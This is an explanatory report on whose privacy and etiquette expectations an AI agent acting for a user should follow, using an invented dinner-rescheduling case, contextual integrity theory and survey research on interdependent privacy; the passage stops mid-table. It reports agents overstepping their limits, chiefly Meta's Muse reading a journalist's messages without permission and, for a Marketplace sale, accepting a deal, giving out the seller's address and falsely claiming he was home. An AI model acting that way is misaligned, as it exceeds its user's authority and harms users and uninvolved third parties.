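# Whose privacy and etiquette expectations an AI agent should follow when it acts for a user

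## The choice an agent faces when people expect different things

An AI agent takes actions for a person, such as sending messages, booking tables, sharing files or making calls, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Consumer agents spread quickly in the autumn of 2026. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports soaring downloads of Meta's agent Muse after its September launch, and a rival line of "always on" helpers from OpenAI. Much of what such an agent does reaches other people, who receive its messages or are the subject of them, and usually nobody asked them whether they wanted an agent involved. They also disagree, with the agent's owner and with one another, about what is acceptable to pass on about a friend or colleague and how to behave when doing so. The agent therefore needs some rule for whose expectations to follow.

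Suppose Dana asks her agent to tell the friends she meets for dinner that the date is moving from the 12th to the 19th. The agent searches her inbox for the details and learns that the date is moving because her friend Sam starts chemotherapy on the 12th and has asked Dana to come along. Sam is not in the dinner group but works with one of its members. Dana did not say what else to tell the group, and at least four different messages would do what she asked.

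| Message to the group | What the group learns | Default that would send it |
|---|---|---|
| "Dinner moves from the 12th to the 19th." | The new date | The strictest plausible norm |
| "A friend needs me on the 12th, so dinner moves to the 19th." | That Dana has a reason, and that it concerns a friend | Sam's norm |
| "A friend of mine starts hospital treatment on the 12th, so dinner moves to the 19th." | That a friend of Dana's is ill | The average person's judgment |
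| "Sam starts chemotherapy on the 12th and I'm going along, so dinner moves to the 19th." | Who is ill, and with what sort of illness | Dana's norm |

A default is what the agent does when nobody has told it what the people affected want. Each row of the table depends on an assumption about those people. Suppose Dana's friends give one another real reasons and think it cold to move a dinner without one. An agent that follows the user's norm then sends the full reason. Suppose also that Sam's friends think news of an illness is the patient's to share, but would not mind Dana saying that a friend needs her. The population average is the judgment most people in some named population would give, and most people might conceivably accept a mention of illness that names no one. The strictest plausible norm is the most restrictive expectation that someone affected could reasonably hold. Someone could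 reasonably object that even "a friend needs me" invites the question of which friend, so the agent would send only the date.

The rows would differ if Sam and Dana had different backgrounds. Sam's norm would permit the full reason if Sam's family and friends talked freely about their health, and Dana's would call for sending only the date if Dana had grown up among people who keep their excuses short. The four defaults often agree, and then nobody needs to choose between them. If the restaurant had closed for repairs, for example, all four would have allowed the agent to say so.

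The message about an unnamed friend's treatment may still reveal who the friend is. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents leak personal data, describes leaks in which the agent omits the protected fact but gives a recipient enough context to deduce it. Sam's co-worker may know that Sam is away from the 12th and that Sam and Dana are close, and could then work out that the friend is Sam. *InferPriv* (2026) tests directly for this kind of leak by having one model draft a reply from a user's stored memories and a second model, which sees only the reply, try to guess the sensitive fact. Group messages make the problem worse because everyone reads the same words. *MuPPET* (2026), a set of 562 invented workplace group chats in which an assistant answers for one participant, therefore counts a disclosure as acceptable only if it suits every person in the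 chat, as *PrivacyFlow* describes it. By that standard, Dana's agent may not tell the group anything that would be inappropriate to tell the co-worker.

### The people and the information flow in Dana's message

Dana is the user, the person the agent acts for. The subject is the person the information is about. Sam is a subject if the message mentions the treatment, and Dana is one to a small degree, since the group learns how she will spend the 12th. A recipient is a person or service that receives the information or the action, here the members of the dinner group. A third party is anyone the agent's action affects, apart from the user. Sam and the group members are all third parties, so one person can fill two of these roles at once.

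A norm is a group's shared expectation about what is appropriate in a situation, while a preference is what one person wants, whether or not it fits the norm. In many circles, the norm is that patients decide who hears of their illness. Sam might prefer that nobody at work know before the summer or, against custom, that Dana tell everybody so Sam doesn't have to. If Sam's email includes a line such as "please keep this to yourself", the agent has evidence of a preference, which is a better guide than a default. More often, the agent knows only about the treatment and must fall back on what people generally expect in such situations.

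Researchers who study privacy in AI agents mostly rely on contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum developed in work published in 2004 and 2009. It holds that a flow of information preserves privacy when it follows the norms of its context. The theory describes each flow by five parameters: the kind of information, its subject, the sender, the recipient, and the condition under which the information is passed on. The parameters for the fullest of Dana's four messages are as follows.

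| Parameter | Meaning | In Dana's message |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who passes the information on | Dana, through her agent |
| Recipient | Who receives it | The dinner group, with Sam's co-worker in it |
| Subject | Whom it is about | Sam |
| Information type | What kind of information it is | An illness, its treatment and the starting date |
| Transmission principle | The condition or purpose under which it passes | Sam told a friend in order to have company at the hospital; Dana passes it on to explain a change of date |

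According to the summary in *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a flow respects contextual integrity when all five parameters conform to the norms of the prevailing context. Whether the facts are secret does not matter in itself. Sam's email to Dana contained exactly the same facts and broke no norm. The problem arises when facts from that exchange appear in another one. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a paper on AI systems that remember earlier conversations, gives an example close to Dana's, in which a user mentions a medical matter while seeking health advice and the system later draws on it when drafting an email to a colleague.

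The verdict depends on all five parameters together, so changing any one of them can reverse it. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of John, whose calendar shows that he is talking to other companies about a new job. An agent that mentions this in an email to John's manager violates a norm, but the disclosure would be acceptable if the agent had taken the same fact from the transcript of a meeting the manager attended. Similarly, if Sam had told the whole dinner group about the treatment a month ago, with the co-worker at the table, Dana's agent could write the full reason without harming anyone.

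Two of the parameters, the sender and the subject, are harder to apply to agents than the table suggests. Dana is the sender in that the message goes out under her name, but she may never have read it, and the company that runs the agent has also handled Sam's news. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) describes a panel discussion, with Nissenbaum among the speakers, on how agents complicate the usual understanding of senders, receivers and accountability. Participants listed default settings and the delegation of tasks among the topics that still need research. The subject is difficult because some methods for teaching an agent its user's privacy wishes leave out third parties. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the model to assume that the subject is always the user. That assumption works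 for a request for Dana's own address but fails for her message, because even a perfect record of her wishes would not include Sam's.

### Why the agent has to choose

Dana could have settled the matter in her instruction, but people rarely do. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) calls real requests to agents "fundamentally underspecified", since speakers expect listeners to fill in the constraints they leave out. The paper tested 16 models on 205 simulated scenarios in which the request looked simple but the right solution depended on something the agent could discover by exploring its surroundings. The best model passed 48.3% of them. The scenarios covered accessibility needs and catastrophic risks as well as privacy boundaries, and the result dates from February 2026, so it is weak evidence of how well a current agent would handle Sam's news. It does show that agents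 of that generation often missed what a listener should have inferred.

Telling users to be more explicit only partly solves the problem. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents working from incomplete instructions, found that agents complied less well with unclear constraints and seldom asked for clarification about them. It advises users to state constraints before delegating, such as which data sources the agent may open and which changes need approval. To do this, Dana would have to foresee that a message about a dinner date would lead the agent to an email about chemotherapy. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes more generally that an agent turns a single instruction into actions across different services, and that the relevant contexts and norms may be hard to identify in advance.

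Saying as little as possible doesn't avoid the choice either. Giving only the date is itself one of the four defaults, and it can do harm if Dana's friends take it as a snub. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes an experiment in which researchers had models reason, before answering, about which details a task needed and which to withhold. Leaks fell, but the models sometimes kept back information that the task required. With one small model, Mistral-7B, the leakage rate dropped from 47.9% to 28.8%, and the helpfulness score dropped from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3. Helpfulness rose for two of the other three models, so the method doesn't always make a model less helpful. An agent can thus over-share, by disclosing something that a person affected would reject, or over-withhold, by keeping back something that the task needed and everyone would have accepted.

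The choice is harder for an agent than for most human helpers because an agent reads so much more. If Dana asks a neighbour to pass on the new date, the neighbour knows only that date and can give away nothing else. An agent searches, and as *Privacy Conductor* explains, the model itself decides when to query and what to query for, so nobody knows beforehand which documents it will read. It can read a lot. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* relays the journalist Jason Aten's account of finding Muse copying his message database up to row 187,462. He says he had never given it permission to read his messages, and how it gained access remains unclear.

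The agent may also keep what it reads. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, a researcher extracted instructions for an hourly routine in which Muse can create a separate page on each person the user deals with, including relatives and colleagues. Meta says that each user's data sits on a separate virtual machine that other users and agents cannot reach. This protects Sam from strangers who use Muse, but not from what Dana's own agent writes to Sam's co-worker.

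Leaks of this kind can happen without an attacker. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tested agents that operate ordinary applications, found that cooperative agents leak information because they put more into their output than the task calls for. Staab and colleagues ran an agent through 39 sequences of office and household tasks, with 240 steps in total, and counted 87 privacy failures. Sixty-seven of them occurred on steps where the agent had completed the task, so a user who checked only whether the job got done would have missed them. In one failure that closely resembles Dana's case, the agent was asked to send out the itinerary for a family reunion and told a vendor and the family group about relatives' health needs, a separation and a planned proposal.

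They then built a larger benchmark of 986 task sequences, on which six models avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of individual steps. Only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences had no leaks, because a single leak at any step fails the sequence. A plain instruction to respect privacy changed the step-level rate by at most 3.2 percentage points.

These numbers are good evidence that agents share too much, although language models wrote the scenarios and judged the results. We can't use them to work out the right message for Dana. The benchmark lists which characters may know each sensitive fact, and an agent fails when it tells anyone else. Nobody has written such a list for Sam's treatment, and Dana, Sam and a panel of strangers would write different ones. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) takes a similar approach, simulating conversations between two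 language models, one of which holds private information that the other wants. The models holding the information told the rightful recipients what they needed, but also told people who had no right to it. Here too, the designers first had to decide who the rightful recipients were.

### Privacy and etiquette

Privacy concerns what an agent shares, and etiquette concerns whether and how it should act. An agent can get both wrong. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a computer keyboard. Sataua reports that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that the price was lowball and that the buyer had driven 30 minutes to Robb's home when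 Robb was out.

Giving out the address breached Robb's privacy. Accepting the offer, arranging the pickup and claiming to be at home were faults of conduct, and much of the harm fell on the buyer. If Robb had approved sharing the address beforehand, there would have been no breach of privacy, but the buyer would still have waited outside for someone who wasn't there.

Even if Dana's agent sends only the new date, it has to decide whether to write to the group before anyone has checked that the 19th suits them, whether to write as Dana or say that it is her assistant, and whether to send the message at midnight or wait until morning. There is less evidence on whether agents follow unstated rules about such choices than on leaks. In *NormAct* (2026), three planning models for embodied agents, which act in physical surroundings, did not reliably follow unstated social norms unless prompted to.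 This result applies to messages and bookings only by analogy.

Anyone setting a default for cases like Dana's, or judging one that a developer has set, first needs to identify the people the action exposes. They then need evidence of what those people accept, how far they agree, and how much their expectations vary with role, country and age. Researchers dispute whether such expectations depend on the situation or on the kind of person. The same questions apply to how the agent treats third parties, and the law and developers' own rules exclude some options in advance. The next step is to choose among the four defaults, each of which has defenders and drawbacks. After that, the work is to learn what particular people want and to ask them when the agent cannot tell.

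## Listing the people an action exposes

Dana can decide what the dinner group learns about her, but she can't decide alone what it learns about Sam, even if she clicks "allow" when her agent asks to read her inbox. Researchers call this problem, in which one person's choices expose information about other people, interdependent privacy. *Interdependent Privacy* (Biczók and Chia, 2013) introduced the term in discussing Facebook apps, which could then collect data about a user's friends with only the user's agreement. *A Survey on Interdependent Privacy* (Humbert, Trubert and Huguenin, 2019) reports that Biczók and Chia examined about 27,000 apps, of which 518 asked for friends' personal information and some 18,000 asked for basic data that revealed the user's list of friends.

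Biczók and Chia also modelled the choice as a game between two friends who each decide whether to install an app. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app is worth 2 to whoever installs it and reduces the other friend's payoff by 3 through lost privacy. Each friend gains 2 by installing, whatever the other does, so both install and each ends up at −1. If neither had installed, both would be at 0. Each friend agreed to the app's terms but not to the other's install, which caused the privacy loss. Connecting an agent to an inbox is similar, since Dana gets the convenience and the people who write to her bear much of the exposure.

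Dana can only give up her own claims, so asking her for consent more carefully would not fix this. In 2011, Wang and colleagues interviewed eleven US undergraduates about Facebook apps. Four raised the problem, and one of them pointed out that a user's friends had never agreed to the app's terms.

The app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, "thisisyourdigitallife", was installed by 270,000 people but harvested 87 million profiles, or about 320 per installation (Liu and Biczók, 2024, *IDPFilter*). Facebook's permissions let an app read the profiles of its users' friends, so well over 99% of the people in the data had never installed the app.

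### How one person's data exposes another

Humbert and colleagues distinguish data that features several people from data that seems to concern one person but reveals something about others. Photos are the plainest example of the former, since anyone who opens the file sees everyone in it. Most of the other risks in their survey work by inference, and the survey groups them by kind of data:

- **Profiles.** Friends tend to resemble one another, so what one discloses is a clue to the rest. From a sample of about 1.7 million Facebook profiles in New York, Dey and colleagues inferred the ages of more than 70% of users to within two years, using the birth years of their friends and friends' friends.
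- **Genomes.** Relatives share DNA. In a simulation on a family of 17, the father lost about 90% of his genomic privacy once an observer knew the genomes of his parents, his wife and four of his children.
- **Location.** If a post shows that two people are together, the whereabouts of one give away the other's.
- **Aggregate statistics.** Publishers often add random noise to statistics so that no single record can be recovered. The usual guarantee assumes that the records are independent of one another, and friends' records are not.

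Sam's email is like a group photo because it exposes several people. It contains Sam's news, Dana's plans and perhaps a remark about Sam's brother. A calendar entry reading "hospital with Sam" is like a location post because it shows where Sam will be. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2019) traces these dependencies to our ties to others, our similarities to them and our differences from them. This grouping is easier to use when looking for people an agent might miss. Differences, for example, can identify someone by elimination. If Sam's co-worker knows that one of Dana's friends will be in hospital on the 12th, and knows where most of the others will be, the friend unaccounted for is probably the one in hospital.

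A service can collect information about people who avoid it. Humbert and colleagues cite Benjamin Mako Hill, who ran his own email server for 15 years and then found that Google had most of his correspondence anyway, because the people he wrote to used Gmail. Likewise, Sam could refuse to use any AI agent, and Dana's agent could still read the email about chemotherapy.

### How people handle one another's information

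An agent could let its user decide for everyone affected if users guarded their friends' information as carefully as their own. In *Using Conjoint Analysis to Investigate the Value of Interdependent Privacy*, Pu and Grossklags (2015) tested how much weight people give to their friends' information. They had 400 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, rank nine versions of an invented app. The versions differed in price, popularity among friends, and how much data the app took about the user and the user's friends. The rankings yield a price for each feature, because collecting friends' photos may lower a version's rank as much as a certain price increase does.

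| What the app would collect | Value when friends' data does not improve the app | Value when it does |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own full profile | $2.31 | $2.04 |
| The full profiles of all the user's friends | $1.56 | $0.98 |
| One average friend's full profile | Under 3 cents | Under 3 cents |

A full profile in the study included email address, birthday, photos and location. Pu and Grossklags conclude that people behave like "privacy egoists" when they choose apps. Their numbers need some care because they dropped about half the participants for rankings that made no sense, such as preferring a paid app that took more of their data to a free one that took none. The figure for one friend is also an average over everybody on a friends list, most of them probably acquaintances, so it is weak evidence of how Dana would treat a close friend's cancer. A survey of 199 Facebook users by Krasnova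 and colleagues, which Pu and Grossklags cite, found that people often expressed more concern about their friends' data than about their own. But the survey only asked people to state their concern, while the ranking task made people give something up to protect their friends' data.

The comparison between the two money columns matters more for agents. People valued their friends' data less when the app worked better with it. Pu and Grossklags (2017) studied this again with 931 participants in *Valuating friends' privacy*, and Humbert and colleagues report that usefulness had the same effect. Participants also valued their friends' data less when they believed it was anonymous. Almost anything an agent reads about a friend could help with some task, so agents put their users in a situation where people tend to value their friends' data less.

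When people find out about shared photos that show them, conflict can follow. According to Humbert and colleagues, Such and colleagues (2017) found that 99.3% of the people they surveyed had experienced conflicts over shared photos, some as the uploader and some as a person in the picture. Most of the conflicts were on Facebook and involved pictures from social events. Humbert and colleagues do not describe how Such's team recruited its participants, so the figure can't be treated as a rate for the general public. Of 414 people surveyed by Henne and colleagues, 52% had learned only by chance of shared photos that showed them. In a survey of 460 people by Chutikulrungsee and Burmeister, more than a quarter had asked someone to take a picture down.

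Asking afterwards is one way people negotiate over shared information. In *Networked privacy*, Marwick and boyd (2014) draw on 166 interviews with American teenagers in 17 states between 2006 and 2011 to argue that no individual controls what circulates in a social network. Members of a group settle it together through shared norms, trust and a sense of who is listening. Ramón, a 17-year-old soccer player hoping for a college scholarship, had befriended university coaches on Facebook. His friend Matthew, who limited his own account to people his age, posted crude jokes on Ramón's pictures and was horrified to learn that the coaches could read them. Both boys had managed their own settings sensibly, but Matthew had misjudged Ramón's audience, which he had no practical way of checking.

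The teenagers had some clever defences. Carmen, also 17, wanted her friends to know that she was sad about a break-up without alarming her mother, so she posted a cheerful line from a Monty Python song. Her friends knew that the song came from a crucifixion scene and texted her at once, while her mother was pleased that she seemed to be doing so well. Mostly, though, the teenagers confided in people they trusted not to pass things on. Marwick and boyd say that their sample does not represent teenagers in general, and Facebook has changed a great deal since. But their account of how trust serves as a form of control does not depend on a representative sample or on how Facebook worked then.

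Marwick and boyd object that contextual integrity treats contexts as stable and easy to recognise, whereas people in a network keep shaping the context together and may understand it differently. One of them had her students break an unspoken rule online, and some chose to comment on friends' old photos. All their Facebook friends could already see those photos, but the comments put them in front of everyone again. Some students lost friends over it, and others got messages asking them to stop. So even if everyone in a group can open the place where an agent found a fact, someone in the group may still mind the agent bringing it up.

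When Sam told Dana about the treatment, Sam relied on Dana's discretion and on an unspoken understanding between them. The agent has the email but was not part of that understanding.

### What changes when an agent holds the inbox, calendar, contacts and memory

Liu and Biczók sort the permissions that apps request by what they expose about people other than the user. Some, such as reading the contact list on Android, give direct access to other people's data. Others, such as access to stored files, the microphone or precise location, may expose it depending on how they are used. The rest expose nobody else. By this test, access to an inbox, a contact list or a calendar with guests falls in the first group. A useful personal agent needs all three, so a user who wants it to work can hardly refuse them. Liu and Biczók describe the same problem with a Firefox ad blocker that cannot work without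 permissions that would also let it read the user's web chats.

*Addressing the Address Books' (Interdependent) Privacy Issues*, by Salehzadeh Niksirat, Velykoivanenko and colleagues, treats contact lists as a privacy problem in their own right, since people store details about others on online services. For example, the phone app Truecaller uploads the address book of whoever installs it and lets users label unknown numbers for other users to see. Liu and Biczók write that in 2019 this put at risk the cover of an investigative journalist working in an unfriendly country.

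The number of people involved also grows with each task. Suppose Dana's agent searches her mail for "12th" to find out why the dinner is moving. The search may return Sam's email, a colleague's note about a job interview that day and a school's message about her nephew. None of these people has anything to do with the dinner, but the agent now has facts about each of them while it writes to six of Dana's friends.

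The agent's memory then carries facts from one task into the next. If the agent notes that Sam is having chemotherapy, the note may help it remind Dana to call Sam in March. The agent may also use the note when Dana asks for help with a reference for Sam, or with a group email about who can take on extra work. By then it may have nothing showing that the fact came from a private message. The pages that Meta's Muse can keep on its user's contacts make such reuse easy.

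Having the user approve each message catches some of these leaks but can miss many. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) reports a study in which 300 people in the United States wrote a reply in one of six everyday situations and then compared it with an agent's reply. The agent replies were chosen because they contained every sensitive item in the scenario, and participants were not asked about privacy until after the comparison. In that comparison, 48.0% preferred the agent's reply or thought both were good. The rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in the participants' own drafts. It would rise to 38.4% if those who preferred the agent's reply sent it, and to 55.0% if those who thought both were good also did so.

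In two of the six situations, the leak concerned someone else. A reply to a friend about a job opening mentioned another candidate's traumatic experience, and a therapist's Facebook post gave details of a patient's recovery. The replies were chosen in advance, so the results show how people review drafts, not how often an agent leaks. The participants also decided which items were harmful, so the percentages don't reflect the views of the candidate or the patient. Those views might well differ, since *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that people draw the line in different places depending on whether they are the sender, the subject or the recipient.

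### A procedure for listing them

The findings above suggest working through the following steps before an agent acts, or when judging what it has done:

1. Write out the action itself, with its exact words, attachments and addressees. The instruction is too vague to work from.
2. Name every recipient separately, including each member of a group and anyone who can open the thread later.
3. For each fact in the draft, name the person it is about, even if the draft only describes that person.
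4. Go through the recipients again and ask whom each of them could identify by adding what they already know. Include people they might identify wrongly.
5. Trace each fact to the place where the agent found it, and note who supplied it and for what purpose.
6. Add anyone who will have to do something, or go without something, because of the action.
7. Note whom the agent will keep information about when the task is over.
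8. Cross out anyone for whom the action changes nothing.

Checking the names in headers and tags is a poor substitute for the third step. A study of 128 Facebook users by Ilia and colleagues, summarised by Humbert and colleagues, found that more than 87% of pictures had only one tag, although 75% showed at least two distinguishable faces. Similarly, an email thread can discuss people who aren't in the "to" line.

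The procedure gives a different list for each of the four drafts of Dana's message. The first draft only changes the date, the second says "a friend needs me", the third says a friend is having hospital treatment, and the fourth gives the full reason and names Sam.

| Person | How the action reaches them | Drafts in which it does |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | The group learns something of her plans | All four |
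| Members of the dinner group | They must keep the 19th free | All four |
| Sam | The group reads about the illness, or the co-worker works out who is ill | The full reason; probably the hospital draft; possibly "a friend needs me" |
| Sam's co-worker | Learns of a colleague's illness and has to decide how to behave at work | The full reason; probably the hospital draft |
| Another friend of Dana's who is away on the 12th | The group may take this friend for the patient | The hospital draft; possibly "a friend needs me" |
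| Sam's family | May hear that the news is out before Sam has told everyone | The full reason |

Two of these people are easy to miss. The co-worker is a recipient who might learn too much, and who would also bear the burden of knowing about a colleague's chemotherapy without the colleague's knowledge. The other friend is on the list because the draft is vague. Leaving out Sam's name gives Sam some protection, but it also spreads suspicion to everyone who fits the description.

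If the agent sends only the date, Sam no longer belongs in the table. The seventh step still applies, because the agent has read Sam's email and may store its contents. It may also store information about the nephew and the colleague with the job interview, whichever draft it sends.

The eighth step is to keep the list short enough to use, since a determined reader could connect Dana's dinner to dozens of people. A sensible limit is to include only those whom an actual recipient could plausibly identify and who would care. That limit takes judgment, and different people will apply it differently.

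Being on the list does not give a person a veto. Liu and Biczók propose a filter that removes information about other people before an app receives it, and many apps would lose little by it. But an agent behind a complete filter could not tell who is coming to dinner. Too much caution on other people's behalf can also do harm. Humbert and co-workers modelled relatives deciding whether to share their genomes and found that, unless the relatives coordinated, those who cared about one another's privacy could end up worse off as a group than purely selfish ones, because each held back too much. Most of the people on Dana's list expect to hear about a change of date and need no further thought.

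### Treating the user's account as the user's own

The most likely mistake is to skip the list and treat everything in the user's account as the user's to share. Software encourages this with permission screens that ask for access to "your" contacts and "your" messages, and data protection law, as Liu and Biczók read it, leaves information about other people in a grey zone. Some research prompts build the mistake in, like the one described earlier that tells the model to assume the subject is always the user. People are prone to it too. Liu and Biczók note that users faced with a vague permission tend to protect their own privacy and overlook their friends'.

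The error can go unnoticed for a long time because most of what an agent handles does concern its user. It also gets worse as the agent learns from its user. Suppose Dana has often let her agent explain her absences frankly, mentioning her migraines and a minor operation. If the agent records this as "Dana is open about health," it will conclude that it can be open about Sam's health too.

A tester can check for this mistake with two inboxes that differ only in who is ill. In one, Sam writes about starting chemotherapy on the 12th. In the other, a clinic writes to Dana that her own chemotherapy starts that day. In both cases, the tester tells the agent that Dana likes her friends to know why plans change, then asks it to move the dinner. When Dana is the patient, the agent can reasonably give the full reason based on her wishes. If it also gives the full reason when Sam is the patient, it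 has treated Dana's permission as covering Sam's information.

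## Finding out which information flows people accept, and how far they agree

After listing the people a message affects, a designer needs to know what they would accept. Sam could answer in a sentence, but an agent can't ask everyone on the list before every message, so it needs some idea of what people generally accept in such situations. Most of the evidence comes from vignette surveys, in which people judge short invented situations whose details the researchers vary systematically.

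### Building a vignette survey

A researcher can write down possible values for each of the five parameters of contextual integrity, combine them into sentences and ask people how acceptable each sentence is. For Dana's case, the sender could always be Dana and the subject always Sam. The recipient could be the dinner group or Sam's employer, the information could be that Sam is ill or that Sam is starting chemotherapy, and there could be a condition that Sam has agreed or no condition. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sentences.

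Comparing sentences that differ in only one parameter shows what that parameter changes. Suppose people rated the four sentences about chemotherapy from −2 (completely unacceptable) to +2 (completely acceptable), with these invented averages:

| Who hears about the chemotherapy | No condition stated | Sam has agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The dinner group | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Sam's employer | −1.6 | −0.8 |

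Sam's agreement raises the rating by 1.8 points for the group and by 0.8 for the employer. Reporting only the average effect, 1.3 points, would hide this difference. Contextual integrity predicts that the effect of one factor can depend on another in this way.

With longer lists of values, there are thousands of combinations, so each participant rates only some of them and the researchers pool the answers. In 2016, for example, Martin and Nissenbaum gave 569 people vignettes that varied who received the information and on what terms.

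### Universities and smart homes

Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues applied the method to universities in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016). They listed people such as professors, teaching assistants and academic advisers, information such as grades and library records, and conditions such as the sender having asked the student's permission. A program turned these lists into about 1,400 questions. One question was, in effect, whether a professor may share a student's transcript with the student's adviser if the student is doing badly. More than 450 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered yes, no or irrelevant.

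They wanted rules that software could enforce. When enough respondents approved a flow, it became a rule in Datalog, a logic programming language. A theorem prover could check whether the approved rules together allowed something the respondents had rejected. The published version, *Learning Privacy Expectations by Crowdsourcing Contextual Informational Norms* (2016), reports "strong majoritarian consensus" on the norms. But the rules don't record how many respondents disagreed, so if 55% approve one flow and 95% approve another, and both clear the threshold, the software treats them the same.

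Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, replaced the yes-or-no answers with the five-point scale used above. They listed eight household devices, eight recipients, nine kinds of information and thirteen conditions, one of which was no condition. These could be combined into 7,488 flows, of which they kept 3,840 after removing those that made little sense, such as a refrigerator sending its owner's heart rate. They divided these into 48 sets, each about one device and one kind of information, and gave each participant one set. Of the 2,000 US adults they recruited, 269 failed an attention check. The remaining 1,731 gave about 37 ratings per question. The survey took less than six hours and cost $2,800.

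The table gives the lowest and highest average rating for several conditions across the recipients.

| Condition on the flow | Range of average ratings |
|---|---|
| The owner has consented | 0.58 to 1.38 |
| There is an emergency | −0.33 to 0.86 |
| The owner is notified | −0.82 to 0.40 |
| The recipient stores the information indefinitely | −1.53 to −0.87 |
| The recipient uses it for advertising | −1.51 to −1.24 |

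Consent was the only condition that made the average positive for every recipient. A privacy policy that permitted the flow raised the average slightly, but it stayed negative for nearly all recipients.

The recipient and the condition affected ratings more than the device and the kind of information did. Average ratings ranged from −1.53 to 1.38 across pairs of recipient and condition, but only from −0.87 to −0.23 across pairs of device and information. The design may have widened this gap, because each participant saw many recipients and conditions side by side in a grid but only one device and one kind of information. Some factors also interacted. For example, people objected less to a refrigerator sending its owner's eating habits (−0.35) than to any other device sending them (−0.73 to −0.53).

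The ratings show that a device owner's consent makes sharing the owner's information acceptable, but they don't show that Dana's consent would do the same for Sam's. Every question was about the owner's information. Apthorpe and colleagues left spouses, children, roommates and guests for later studies, and Sam's position is closer to a guest's.

### Conversations with chatbots

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 US users of ChatGPT about their own conversations with it. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than emails or social media posts but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls.

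Each participant then read 30 short paragraphs in which someone shared their conversations, and rated how appropriate the sharing was from 0 to 100. This gave 9,000 ratings in all, with an average of 37.6. The researchers drew seven details of each paragraph at random, including the recipient, the recipient's country, the purpose and the topic of the conversations. Ratings were 4.15 points lower when users were not told about the collection than when they were asked for consent in advance. Leaving in details that identified the user lowered ratings by 2.03 points, and not anonymising the conversations lowered them by 1.36. The recipient, country, purpose and topic had no detectable effect.

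That seems to contradict the smart-home survey, in which the recipient mattered a great deal, but the choice of recipients may explain the difference. Tran and colleagues asked only about institutions, from hospitals to big technology companies, while Apthorpe and colleagues compared each recipient with the owner's immediate family. People may distinguish sharply between family and outsiders but not much among outsiders. If so, a designer could learn little about messages to friends from a survey about companies.

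The effects were also small compared with the spread of the ratings. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from their average, was 31.3 points, more than seven times the largest effect. The details of a vignette therefore explained little of the variation, most of which came from differences between participants or from inconsistency in their own answers.

### When the average is near neutral

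An average rating can be neutral because hardly anyone minds or because people are evenly split. If ten people rate one of Dana's drafts on the scale from −2 to +2, the average is 0 when all ten choose 0, and also when five choose −2 and five choose +2.

| Ratings from ten people | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ratings of 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two ratings at each of the five points | 0 | 1.4 |
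| Five ratings of −2 and five of +2 | 0 | 2 |

In the top row, nobody will object whether or not the agent sends the draft. In the bottom row, half the people find the message completely unacceptable and the other half find nothing wrong with it. A designer who saw only the averages would treat the two cases alike.

In a survey by Tran and colleagues, people rated whether they would let a company use their chatbot history, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 50 was neutral. The average was 47.7 for improving search results and 46.9 for product recommendations. Both averages are close to neutral, but the answers varied widely, with standard deviations of 32.0 and 32.9. If every score from 0 to 100 had been equally common, the standard deviation would have been about 29, so many people must have been firmly for or firmly against. We would need the full list of answers to tell whether they formed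 two distinct groups.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer. It runs high when one answer is very common, because two people who nearly always tick "acceptable" will often match by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for luck by comparing the disagreement that occurred, D_o, with the disagreement one would expect after shuffling the same ratings at random, D_e:

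α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Draft | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "A friend needs me" | Yes | Yes | No |
| A friend's hospital treatment | Yes | No | No |
| The full reason | No | No | No |

Each draft has three pairs of raters, which makes twelve pairs. Two pairs disagree about the second draft and two about the third, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 4/12 = 0.33. The table contains six yeses and six noes. After one answer is drawn at random, six of the remaining eleven differ from it, so the disagreement expected by chance, D_e, is 6/11 = 0.55. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.33/0.55, or about 0.39, although two-thirds of the pairs agreed. On a five-point scale, a disagreement between opposite ends also lowers alpha more than one between neighbouring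 points. By a common convention, an alpha below 0.67 is low agreement and 0.8 or more is satisfactory.

Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for two raters. If P_o is the share of agreeing pairs and P_e the share expected by chance, κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e). *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used it on a much larger set of judgments, with 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of messages written by AI agents. Annotators marked whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something the task needed, and chose the message they preferred. The chance column in the table is calculated from the other two columns.

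| What annotators judged | Agreeing pairs | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
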